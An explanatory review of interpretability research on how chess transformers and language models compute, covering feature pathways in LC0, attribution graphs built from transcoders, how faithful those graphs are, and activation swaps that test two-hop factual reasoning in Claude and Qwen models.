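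These experiments indicate that the network uses information about later moves. They cover selected puzzles and a look-ahead of only a few moves, so they don't show that it performs a general search. A square can matter because it holds a threatened piece, even if the network doesn't represent a sequence of moves that ends there. The results from the attention heads and the probe make this explanation less likely, but patching one square can't rule it out.

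### Separate pathways for candidate moves

Patching a square changes everything the network represents there. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, instead split the outputs of LC0's attention modules and MLPs into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. To test a feature, they subtract its contribution from the residual stream:

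$$\tilde{h} = h - a_f w_f$$

Here $a_f$ is the strength of feature $f$, and $w_f$ is its direction. They then measure how much this changes the probability of a move and the strength of each later feature. They call the features that matter for a move, together with the effects between them, the move's reasoning pathway.

The meanings of some features were checked against rules about the board. A feature for an opponent's knight matched its rule perfectly. Another feature marks checkmate threats by the opponent's queen. Its rule held in 67% of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases where the rule held. Names for the more complicated tactical features are therefore approximate.

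In one position, White can win at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, which the king can't take because a white bishop on d3 guards the square. LC0 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. In the pathway for the winning move, attention carries information about the bishop's control from d3, and other features represent the squares that an enemy rook on f7 defends. Lin and colleagues attribute the winning move's low probability to features that give too much weight to a defensive role of the pawn on g2. They report that interventions on the features support this account. A single position can't show how often this kind of error explains LC0's bad moves.

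They then measured how much the pathways of different candidate moves overlap and interact, and conclude that LC0 evaluates the moves largely in parallel. Over the layers, the information that matters for a move gathers at its starting and destination squares.

This partly reflects LC0's design. Its output step scores a move from the representations of these two squares, so different moves can use different parts of the network's final state. A language model outputs its move at a single token position, so the information that decides between the candidates has to reach that position. Parallel pathways in LC0 are therefore weak evidence that a language model would process candidate moves as separately. Like other ablations, the subtraction test can also miss redundant features.

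### Stronger play and deeper attention

Maia-3 imitates human chess players of different strengths. It takes the board and an Elo rating, the standard measure of chess skill, as input, so the same weights can imitate a beginner or a strong player. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) uses this to test whether imitating stronger players shifts the computation to other layers.

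The network has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. Litman removes one head at a time and records how much the logit of a given move changes. If $m_\ell$ is the sum of the absolute changes for the heads in layer $\ell$, the average depth of the computation is

$$\text{centre of mass} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

Suppose only layers 1 and 6 matter, with effects of 2 and 1. The centre of mass is (2 × 1 + 1 × 6)/3 ≈ 2.7. If the effect of layer 6 rises to 2, the centre moves to 3.5, although the effect of layer 1 hasn't changed. The centre can therefore get deeper without an early computation having moved.

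Litman first studied forks, moves that attack the king and queen at the same time and so win the queen. Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, and the centre of mass moved deeper at every step. The total shift was 0.88 layers for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. Deeper heads became more important, while a head in an early layer kept roughly the same influence.

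All the move types in the study shifted deeper, including quiet moves that attack nothing. To find out how much was specific to forks, Litman edited the positions so that the same move gave only a check, attacked only the queen, or attacked two less valuable pieces. The table shows the shift in layers:

| Piece | Fork | Check only | Queen attack only | Attack on two other pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
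| Knight | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Bishop | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Rook | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

For the knight, the shift for a fork is larger than the sum of the shifts for a check and a queen attack. Litman suggests that the network treats a fork as more than a check plus a queen attack. That is possible, but there is no reason to expect the shifts to add up, because each is a change in a weighted average.

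Serious mistakes became less likely at higher ratings, but their centres of mass still moved deeper by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, so greater confidence in good moves doesn't fully explain the shift. The logit lens gave a similar result without removing any heads. As the rating rose, the logit for a fork reached 75% of its final value later in the network.

Puzzles that require looking further ahead did not show a larger shift. Compared with the network's best other move in the same position, the shift was 0.15 layers larger for checkmate in one move, 0.10 for checkmate in two and 0.12 for checkmate in three, with overlapping margins of error. If stronger play used the deeper heads to calculate more moves ahead, the shift should probably have been larger for the longer puzzles. The measure also covers only attention heads, not MLPs, so it can't show where the whole computation takes place or how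 many steps it has.

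## Tracing a whole computation with attribution graphs

A lens can show "Texas" in a model's middle layers and "Austin" near the end, but not whether one led to the other. Patching can test that link once a researcher has thought of it. An attribution graph is a diagram showing which internal features influenced which others as the model answered one prompt. It can suggest links that nobody had considered, but researchers still need to test each one on the model itself.

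Two papers that Anthropic published together in March 2025 made the method widely known. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the procedure, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

### Replacing MLPs with sparse features

The main obstacle to such a diagram is the MLP. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so a diagram of neurons is hard to read. Sparse autoencoders give more readable features, but they describe the vector at one point in the network, not the computation that turns it into the next vector. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, explains that a sparse autoencoder feature is typically a combination of a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so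 tracing it back through an MLP requires accounting for all of them.

A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP. It takes in the same input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output $y$ as a sum of a few features. Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it adds to the output:

$$a_i = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(e_i \cdot x), \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_i a_i d_i$$

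JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and $y$ plus a penalty for active features.

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. The average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with the separate ones.

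The shorter graphs contain less information about depth. One feature can represent a computation that the original model repeats in many layers, so counting the steps in a graph does not give the number of layers the model needed. In the same example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph omits this interaction, and Ameisen and colleagues note that the graph would be unfaithful to the original model if the interaction also happens there.

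### A replacement model for one prompt

Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's output produces a replacement model that can run on any text, but its errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models for an 18-layer research model on prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The best replacement model had the same top token as the original on 50% of these prompts.

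To study one prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's approximation of it. They add this difference to the transcoder's output as a constant error term. They also fix the attention weights and the divisors in the rescaling steps at their values from this run.

The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) stresses that this holds only on the given input. The error terms guarantee the match however poor the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the features perform the same computation as the original MLPs. The local replacement model is still simpler to analyze, because the only nonlinearities left are the features' thresholds.

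### The strength of one edge

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the features active at each position, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. An edge from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ measures how much $s$ contributes to the input of $t$:

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} e_t^{\top}\, J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, d_s^{\,\ell}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ on this prompt, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The matrix $J_{\ell \to \ell_t}$ carries a vector from the position of $s$ to the position of $t$, summing over all routes through the residual stream and the attention heads. Apart from rescaling, a step along the stream doesn't change the vector, and a step through a head multiplies it by the head's attention weight and by $W_O W_V$. Unlike the Jacobian in the J-lens,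 this matrix is specific to a single prompt and excludes the MLPs, which the features replace.

In an example with invented numbers, a "Dallas" feature has strength 4 and writes to two layers before a "Texas" feature at the same position. The match between the written vector and the encoder of "Texas" is 0.5 for one layer and 0.3 for the other, so the edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" is 4 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 3.2. "Texas" also receives +0.6 from a "state" feature, −0.5 from an unrelated feature and +0.7 from error terms. Everything between the features is linear, so the edges add up exactly to the input of "Texas", 4.0. With a threshold of 3, "Texas" is active, but without "Dallas" its input would be 0.8 and it would be inactive.

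### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the ones that matter for the answer, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $N$ is the matrix of these shares, the total influence of each node on each other node, over paths of any length, is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

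Suppose the answer "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a "say Austin" feature and 10% directly from "Texas", and "say Austin" gets half of its input from "Texas". The influence of "Texas" on the answer is then 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4. Because these shares are calculated from absolute values, the result doesn't show whether "Texas" helped or hindered the answer.

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reduces the computation by considering only the 7,500 most influential features. Producing a graph then takes seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen-3 and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

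A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of features, many with similar roles. For example, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts. If the model is completing an acronym, only the initial D matters, so a researcher can combine them into one group, called a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues form these groups by hand because no automatic method they tried covered every case. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this work.

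Grouping features can also make a representation look more general than it is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. A supernode called "say during" would therefore contain different features on different prompts. Similarly, a "full house" group in a poker graph would not establish that the model has one representation for all full houses.

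### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues give Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The intermediate conclusion is Texas. In simplified form, the graph looks like this:

```
Dallas  → Texas ─────────┐
                         ├→ say Austin → "Austin"
capital → say a capital ─┘

Dallas  → Austin features   (bypassing Texas)
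```

Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general. Both the Texas and "say a capital" features activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score of the answer. The Texas and "say a capital" features also connect directly to the output.

The line at the bottom of the diagram is a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't pass through Texas. It could reflect a learned association between the two cities, which often appear in the same texts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku makes the two-step inference and also uses the shortcut. So two of the accounts that the poker example treated separately both apply here.

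### Suppressing Dallas and replacing Texas

The graph describes the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects. To inhibit a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their normal strength, because setting them to zero often has too little effect on the output.

Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Haiku then named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. When the team inhibited "say a capital", Haiku's completions were no longer capitals. The place and the type of answer therefore seem to reach the output along separate paths.

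Some of these effects were almost certain in advance. With attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next one follows from the same linear weights that determine the edge. It is therefore poor evidence for the graph that inhibiting the Dallas feature weakens the Texas feature. Effects two or more steps away and changes in the answer are better evidence because they can fail to appear. Lindsey and colleagues regard the model's output as the most important test.

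Inhibiting the Dallas features also can't distinguish the two-step path from the shortcut, because both start with Dallas. A more informative test replaces the Texas features while the prompt still mentions Dallas. The team ran the same analysis on a prompt about the state containing Oakland and identified the features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

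This is stronger evidence than if Haiku had answered "California". It also suggests that the shortcut alone was too weak to keep "Austin" as the top answer. But the California features might promote "Sacramento" directly, as the Texas features have a direct connection to "Austin", so the swap doesn't establish that Haiku looks up the capital in a separate step. The "say a capital" experiment supports such a step, because the answer also depended on the request for a capital.

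Lindsey and colleagues repeated the swap with features for other places. When the new place was not a US state, they sometimes had to push the features more strongly before the answer changed. They suggest that these features may fit less naturally into the computation set up by the original prompt. A strong push may also produce unnatural activations, which makes these swaps weaker evidence.

### What the graphs leave out

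Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even in these cases the graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism. The Dallas example therefore shows that Haiku can make a two-step inference without writing out the intermediate step, but not how often it does so.

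One cause of failure is reconstruction error. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and its normalised error was 21.7%. The missing part enters the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs, so any path traced back to one stops there. When a request for malicious code was written with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led Haiku to refuse.

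Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also shows what a head copied from one position to another but not why it attended there. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to features at option B, but not to anything that explains how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. The team separately found three features that seem to mark correct options, and interventions confirmed that these matter. Similarly, if a model answered the poker prompt by attending to the stronger hand and copying its label, the graph would show the copying but not the comparison of the hands.

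Graphs also contain only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers, a researcher has to know that the "can't answer" features are inactive and what suppressed them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin".

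### A replication on a known mechanism

The Dallas prompt has no independently established circuit to check a graph against, so Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method to a task that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had partly reverse-engineered in 2023. GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna and colleagues had found MLP neurons that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later years.

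Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features. The team built a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely outputs. They then tested these features on about 100 prompts with different starting years.

Many of the features were relevant, but their behaviour was less tidy than that of the neurons:

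| Feature | What it promotes | Dependence on the starting year |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | large numbers, especially above 60 | little, so it promotes 62 even after 90 |
| 461858 | numbers from about 10 to 30 | active only for 06 to 14 |
| 349410 | numbers around 11 | active only for 11 |
| 402486 | small numbers, the wrong direction for the task | active only below 27 |
| 399423 | even numbers | active for odd years |

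Feature 399423 also activates just before the second of two opposites in phrases such as "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests it represents opposition in general.

A comparison made of many narrow features looks more like a lookup table than a general rule. GPT-2 might work that way, or the transcoder might have split a general mechanism into special cases. Using a single prompt may also have contributed, since it favours features that happen to respond to 11, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts. Goodfire adds that its measure considers each feature in isolation, although the features act together. The study includes no interventions that could decide between these explanations. It does show that the method can find relevant features without the laborious experiments used to find the original circuit, but the resulting description can differ from the known one.

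### How faithful the graphs are

Researchers have measured faithfulness in several ways, and the results depend heavily on what they compare. The simplest method compares outputs. Goodfire's replacement model reached 59% token accuracy on GPT-2 small. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement with a 0.6-billion-parameter model on its own task prompts. The figure for Anthropic's 18-layer model was only 50%, but Anthropic left out all tokens that were easy for its model to predict. The 2026 paper found no circuit for one of its tasks in the small model, and it concludes that poor transcoders can't explain this. However, a replacement model can produce the same output for different reasons, so high agreement doesn't fully rule that explanation out.

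Two other scores measure how much a graph relies on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt, and it is usually lower because errors enter at every step. If each node gets 20% of its input from errors, a path of three steps retains only 0.8³ ≈ 51%. For one example graph, Ameisen and colleagues give a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which introduces an open library for the method, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 for both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores measure how much of the calculation the features cover, not whether the original model calculates the same way.

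To test the mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and recorded how the later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph had assigned. They also made the same small change in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They diverged further with each layer, even more in size than in direction. A graph is therefore more reliable for a single step between nearby layers than for a chain through the whole network, which is what a trace of multi-step inference needs. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test.

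Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, question whether the features are the right units. They examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, typically around half of feature activations came from features that closely matched a single MLP neuron in both what they respond to and what they write. The remaining features differed more between training runs and had changed less from their random starting values.

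These remaining features also agreed poorly with the MLP's own derivatives. This is a problem for attribution graphs because every edge depends on a feature's encoder and decoder vectors. If those vectors don't correspond to what the MLP does, an edge may describe the transcoder rather than the model. In late layers, features that match neurons made up at least 40% of graph nodes for all but one transcoder. In early layers they made up at most a third, so the problem may be greater there.

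Shabalin and Piotrowski also built replacement models that keep only the most active neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did worse than transcoders on every measure, and Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this for unmodified neurons in Gemma 3 4B. But after they trained one linear map to correct each layer's output, the neurons reproduced the model's predictions better than the transcoders did. The neurons still reproduced the model's activations less accurately, which suggests that part of what transcoders learn doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

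Transcoders keep an advantage over neurons for very specific concepts. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did. Graphs of factual questions often rely on such features. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they found a feature in layer 1 that already responded to "Michael" and "Jordan" as a pair.

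## Two-hop factual questions: finding and using the bridge entity

To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a language model has to look up one fact. To answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it needs two lookups, or hops. It has to work out that the animal is a spider, and then that a spider has eight legs. "Spider" is the bridge entity, the intermediate conclusion that connects the two hops.

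### Recalling one fact

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) is a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. In his review, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, describes how a model recalls a single fact, using Michael Jordan's sport as the example. Early attention brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLPs at that position then use the full name to look up facts about him, including "basketball" and "Chicago", and add them to the residual stream. This position has no access to later tokens, so the lookup can't depend on which fact will be needed. Later attention layers pick out the sport and carry it to the last token, "of", where the model predicts "basketball".

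Researchers at Google DeepMind studied how a language model looks up an athlete's sport. They reduced the lookup to five MLPs, in layers 2 to 6, whose input is the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. On a filtered set of athletes, these MLPs identified the right sport out of baseball, basketball and American football 86% of the time. An attention head in layer 16 extracts the result.

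The lookup has to be nonlinear. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, and any linear score $b$ for basketball would satisfy

$$b(\text{Michael Jordan}) + b(\text{Tim Duncan}) = b(\text{Michael Duncan}) + b(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

If the two real players score highly, the two made-up names must score just as highly on average. A single neuron could avoid this by computing $\max(0,\, m + j - 1)$, where $m$ is 1 if the first name is Michael, $j$ is 1 if the surname is Jordan, and each is otherwise 0. The result is 1 only for the full name.

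The researchers' experiments contradicted the hypothesis that each neuron does this for a group of athletes and adds everything the model knows about them in one step. Performance dropped when they cut the connections between the MLPs, which suggests that later MLPs build on the output of earlier ones. They also removed single neurons, measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan, and found that different facts mostly depended on different neurons.

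One neuron in layer 5 responded mainly to baseball players, and replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on them from 0.167 to 0.284. But the researchers think they mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup, so the route from the name to the sport is better understood than what happens inside the MLPs.

### Adding a second hop

A two-hop question describes an entity instead of naming it. The second lookup depends on the result of the first, so it has to happen in later layers.

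In 2024, Yang and colleagues published one of the first systematic tests of whether models do this. One of their prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They used the logit lens to check whether describing the singer made his name more readable at the end of the description. They also tested whether strengthening the bridge entity made the model's answer more consistent with its answer to the one-hop question about Stevie Wonder's mother. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first hop but moderate for the second, and it varied widely with the type of fact. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

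Later that year, Biran and colleagues examined where each hop takes place. Using Patchscopes, they often found the bridge entity in early layers at the last token of the description. The final answer emerged in later layers at the last token of the prompt. Other studies have since found evidence against a fixed order of hops.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues describe an earlier study as the closest to their own work on internal reasoning. That study used the logit lens to read the bridge entity from the middle layers, then changed the model's answer by altering activations along the directions found with the lens.

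### From eight legs to six

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". They confirmed that the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, then swapped it for "ant" at every token position. This changed the model's top answer from "8" to "6".

The model output a word that follows from a fact about ants, not the word "ant" itself, so this result is stronger evidence than the swap from soccer to rugby.

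The team repeated the experiment on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true bridge entity. A swap counted as a success only if the answer for the new entity became the model's top output. This happened on 27 of the 50 prompts (54%) for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 35 (70%) for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With so few prompts, chance could account for some of the gap between Haiku and the larger models. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

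All 50 bridge entities were single tokens, which suits the J-lens. Just over half of the 112 swaps in another test involved longer names, and the J-lens did much worse on these. The template lens, which builds its vectors from passages that lead up to a word, did about as well on long names as on short ones. For example, the team asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Swapping the template-lens vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not.

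Ablation gives further evidence that two-hop answers depend on the J-space. At each position in a range of layers, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, sparing any token among the model's ten most likely outputs so that they would not simply delete the answer. In the heaviest ablation, accuracy on the two-hop prompts fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions barely changed.

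Recall does depend partly on the J-space, though. The same ablation clearly lowered scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options. Some of these questions take more than one step, but the result makes it harder to claim that two-hop questions need the J-space while one-hop questions don't.

### An answer hidden in the bridge entity

The spider swap could also work for a less interesting reason. Suppose the J-lens vector for "spider" points partly towards "8", and the one for "ant" partly towards "6". In the earlier invented example, swapping 3 units of "spider" with 0.5 units of "ant" changed the activation by

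$$\Delta h = 2.5\,(v_{\text{ant}} - v_{\text{spider}})$$

Suppose each animal's vector has an inner product of 0.2 with the vector for its own number of legs and 0 with the vector for the other number. The swap then lowers the activation's inner product with the "8" vector by 0.5 and raises its inner product with the "6" vector by 0.5. This might be enough to make the model answer "6" without looking up anything about ants.

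To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, and tried both swaps at different depths. If swapping the bridge entity works only because it brings along part of the answer, both swaps should start to work at the same depth. Swapping the bridge entity started to work earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, probably because at these earlier layers the model has found "spider" but has not yet computed "8", so there is no answer to replace.

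The team studied 25 evenly spaced layers, so the gap is about four of them. This gap is a median taken only from successful trials on Sonnet 4.5. It is good evidence that the bridge entity usually comes before the answer when a swap works, but it doesn't show the order of the steps on prompts where the swap failed.

### "Frenchness" plus "capital city"

Nanda considers another way a swap could succeed without two hops. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might connect champagne with a general "Frenchness" and, in parallel, recognise that the question asks for a capital. Adding the two would give "Paris" without the model having to identify France and then look up its capital.

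In symbols, the vectors for the country and its capital would share a component $f$ and differ only in a component $r$ for the type of thing:

$$v_{\text{France}} \approx f_{\text{French}} + r_{\text{country}}, \qquad v_{\text{Paris}} \approx f_{\text{French}} + r_{\text{capital}}$$

If the same holds for China and Beijing, the components for the type cancel when we subtract one country from the other, or one capital from the other:

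$$v_{\text{China}} - v_{\text{France}} \;\approx\; f_{\text{Chinese}} - f_{\text{French}} \;\approx\; v_{\text{Beijing}} - v_{\text{Paris}}$$

A swap moves the activation along such a difference, so swapping the countries would be nearly the same intervention as swapping the capitals. The two should work about equally well at any given depth.

On Sonnet 4.5, swapping the bridge entity was much more effective than swapping the answer in the layers where the model has probably found the bridge entity but not the answer. Nanda therefore thinks the "Frenchness" hypothesis is unlikely. He thinks the result also rules out the simpler idea that the vectors for France and Paris are so similar that replacing one approximately replaces the other.

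The question about legs is hard to explain this way. If "6" were the sum of an "ant" component and a "number of legs" component, it would also have to be the sum of a "bee" component and the same "number of legs" component, so the components for ants and bees would be almost identical. Questions about capitals don't have this problem because each country has its own capital. Questions in which many entities share an answer are therefore a better test of whether a model makes two hops.

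Answering a question can still involve a second hop when the relation between the bridge entity and the answer is simple. Gurnee and colleagues cite Hernandez and colleagues, who approximated the step from a subject to one of its attributes with a linear map. For example, the map for "plays the instrument" turns a representation of Miles Davis into "trumpet". A model can apply such a map only after it has identified the subject, whereas under the "Frenchness" hypothesis it only has to add two vectors, in either order.

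### A replication on Qwen

Nanda and his collaborators Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of Anthropic's experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They had to write new questions that Qwen could answer without written reasoning. For each swap, they measured how much the probability of the new correct answer changed.

Swapping the bridge entity at first appeared to have a weak but real effect, but on closer examination, swapping the answer worked better throughout. On some of the prompts Nanda looked at, the two swaps worked about equally well, as the "Frenchness" hypothesis predicts. He suspects that the questions were too easy and contained too many pairs like France and Paris, whose representations are linearly related.

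This may be right, but it means the replication doesn't independently confirm the main two-hop result. Alternatively, Qwen may handle such questions differently from Claude, or the J-lens may find less accurate directions in Qwen. Comparing the swaps at separate depths would help distinguish these explanations. In a model that makes both hops, the answer swap should still work better than the bridge swap in late layers, because the model has already used the bridge entity by then. The comparison should therefore look for earlier layers where only the bridge swap works.

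Of the other findings, the team reproduced those on translation and misspelled words but not those on rhyme and arithmetic. Nanda thinks mistakes by his own team or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the failures. He still regards the experiments that swapped unwritten intermediate conclusions as some of the most convincing evidence in Anthropic's study.

### Splitting a representation in two

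The swaps described so far used vectors from the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues also built a representation of each bridge entity without the lens. For China, they collected prompts with different hints about the country and different questions about it. They averaged the model's activations on these prompts and subtracted the average over all bridge entities. Because the hints and questions vary, the result should mostly reflect China, which the prompts have in common.

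The team then split each of these vectors into a part made of up to 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance. On 90 two-hop prompts, they swapped one part at a time and recorded how often the answer for the new entity came first:

| What the researchers swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the independent representation | 61% |
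| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The small J-space part was as effective as the J-lens vectors and more than twice as effective as the much larger remainder. As in the sport experiment, most of the remainder's effect apparently came from later layers writing the new entity back into the J-space. The remainder's success rate fell from 28% to 6% when the team held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their normal values.

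Holding these coordinates fixed also keeps the original entity in the J-space. If the team swaps China for France in the remainder, for example, the J-space still represents China at every layer. The 6% therefore shows that the remainder can rarely determine the answer when the J-space represents a different entity. The remainder may still contribute in an ordinary run, where both represent the same entity.

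The J-space part should also have some advantage because J-lens vectors are directions with a strong average effect on the output, while much of the remainder may have little effect. But a direction that promotes the word "France" need not make the model answer "Paris" or "euro". The experiment shows that, at least for these questions, the model reasons about an entity using the same directions that help it name that entity.

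### One swap across many questions

If later layers look up facts about whatever the J-lens vector represents, the same swap should work for any question. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts about France, such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". Replacing the France vector with the China vector made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question.

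These prompts name the country, so the model doesn't have to find a bridge entity. They test only the second hop. The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four entities and four questions in each category. Each of the 16 questions allowed 12 swaps, for a total of 192.

The predicted answer came first in 76 trials, or 40%. The average hides large differences between the categories:

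| Category | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |

Swaps rarely worked for animals but worked more often for months. In the failed trials, the model usually kept its original answer, but the answer expected from the swap had often moved up the ranking. The team therefore doubled the size of the change, which raised the number of successes to 101 (53%).

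Doubling the strength of a swap can create values that the model may never produce itself. In the earlier example, 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 units of "ant" would become −2 and 5.5. The extra successes suggest that many ordinary swaps push in the right direction but not far enough. However, they are weaker evidence of how the model normally answers than successes from ordinary swaps.

Swaps also worked better when the original concept was strongly present. The team measured this as the cosine similarity between the concept's J-lens vector and the residual stream. The similarity was highest for countries and lowest for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for the number words, and the swaps can't distinguish these possibilities.

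A related experiment does involve a bridge entity. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish without stating the language, and then asked questions about that language. At the tokens of the question, they swapped "Spanish" for "French":

| Question or task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
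| Currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |

Across eight passages, the answers to questions like the first three changed in essentially every trial, but the model almost always continued the passage in its original language. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whether or not the task depended on that representation. Judging by the lens alone, the model would therefore have seemed to use the representation to continue the passage, but it must have relied on other information about the language.

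### What a failed swap means

On the 50 two-hop prompts, 30% of the swaps failed on the larger models and 46% failed on Haiku. A swap can fail even when the model uses a bridge entity, so these failures don't show that the models answered without one. Every bridge entity in this set was a single token, which rules out long names as the cause, but several other explanations remain.

The J-lens vector may not exactly match the direction the model uses. Nanda expects the lens's directions to be noisy because it averages over many unrelated texts, and he thinks this is a bigger problem for interventions than for reading. A swap might remove only part of "spider" and add unrelated changes along with "ant". The rest of the activation would still contain information about spiders, and the 28% success rate for remainders shows that later layers can sometimes reconstruct an entity from such information.

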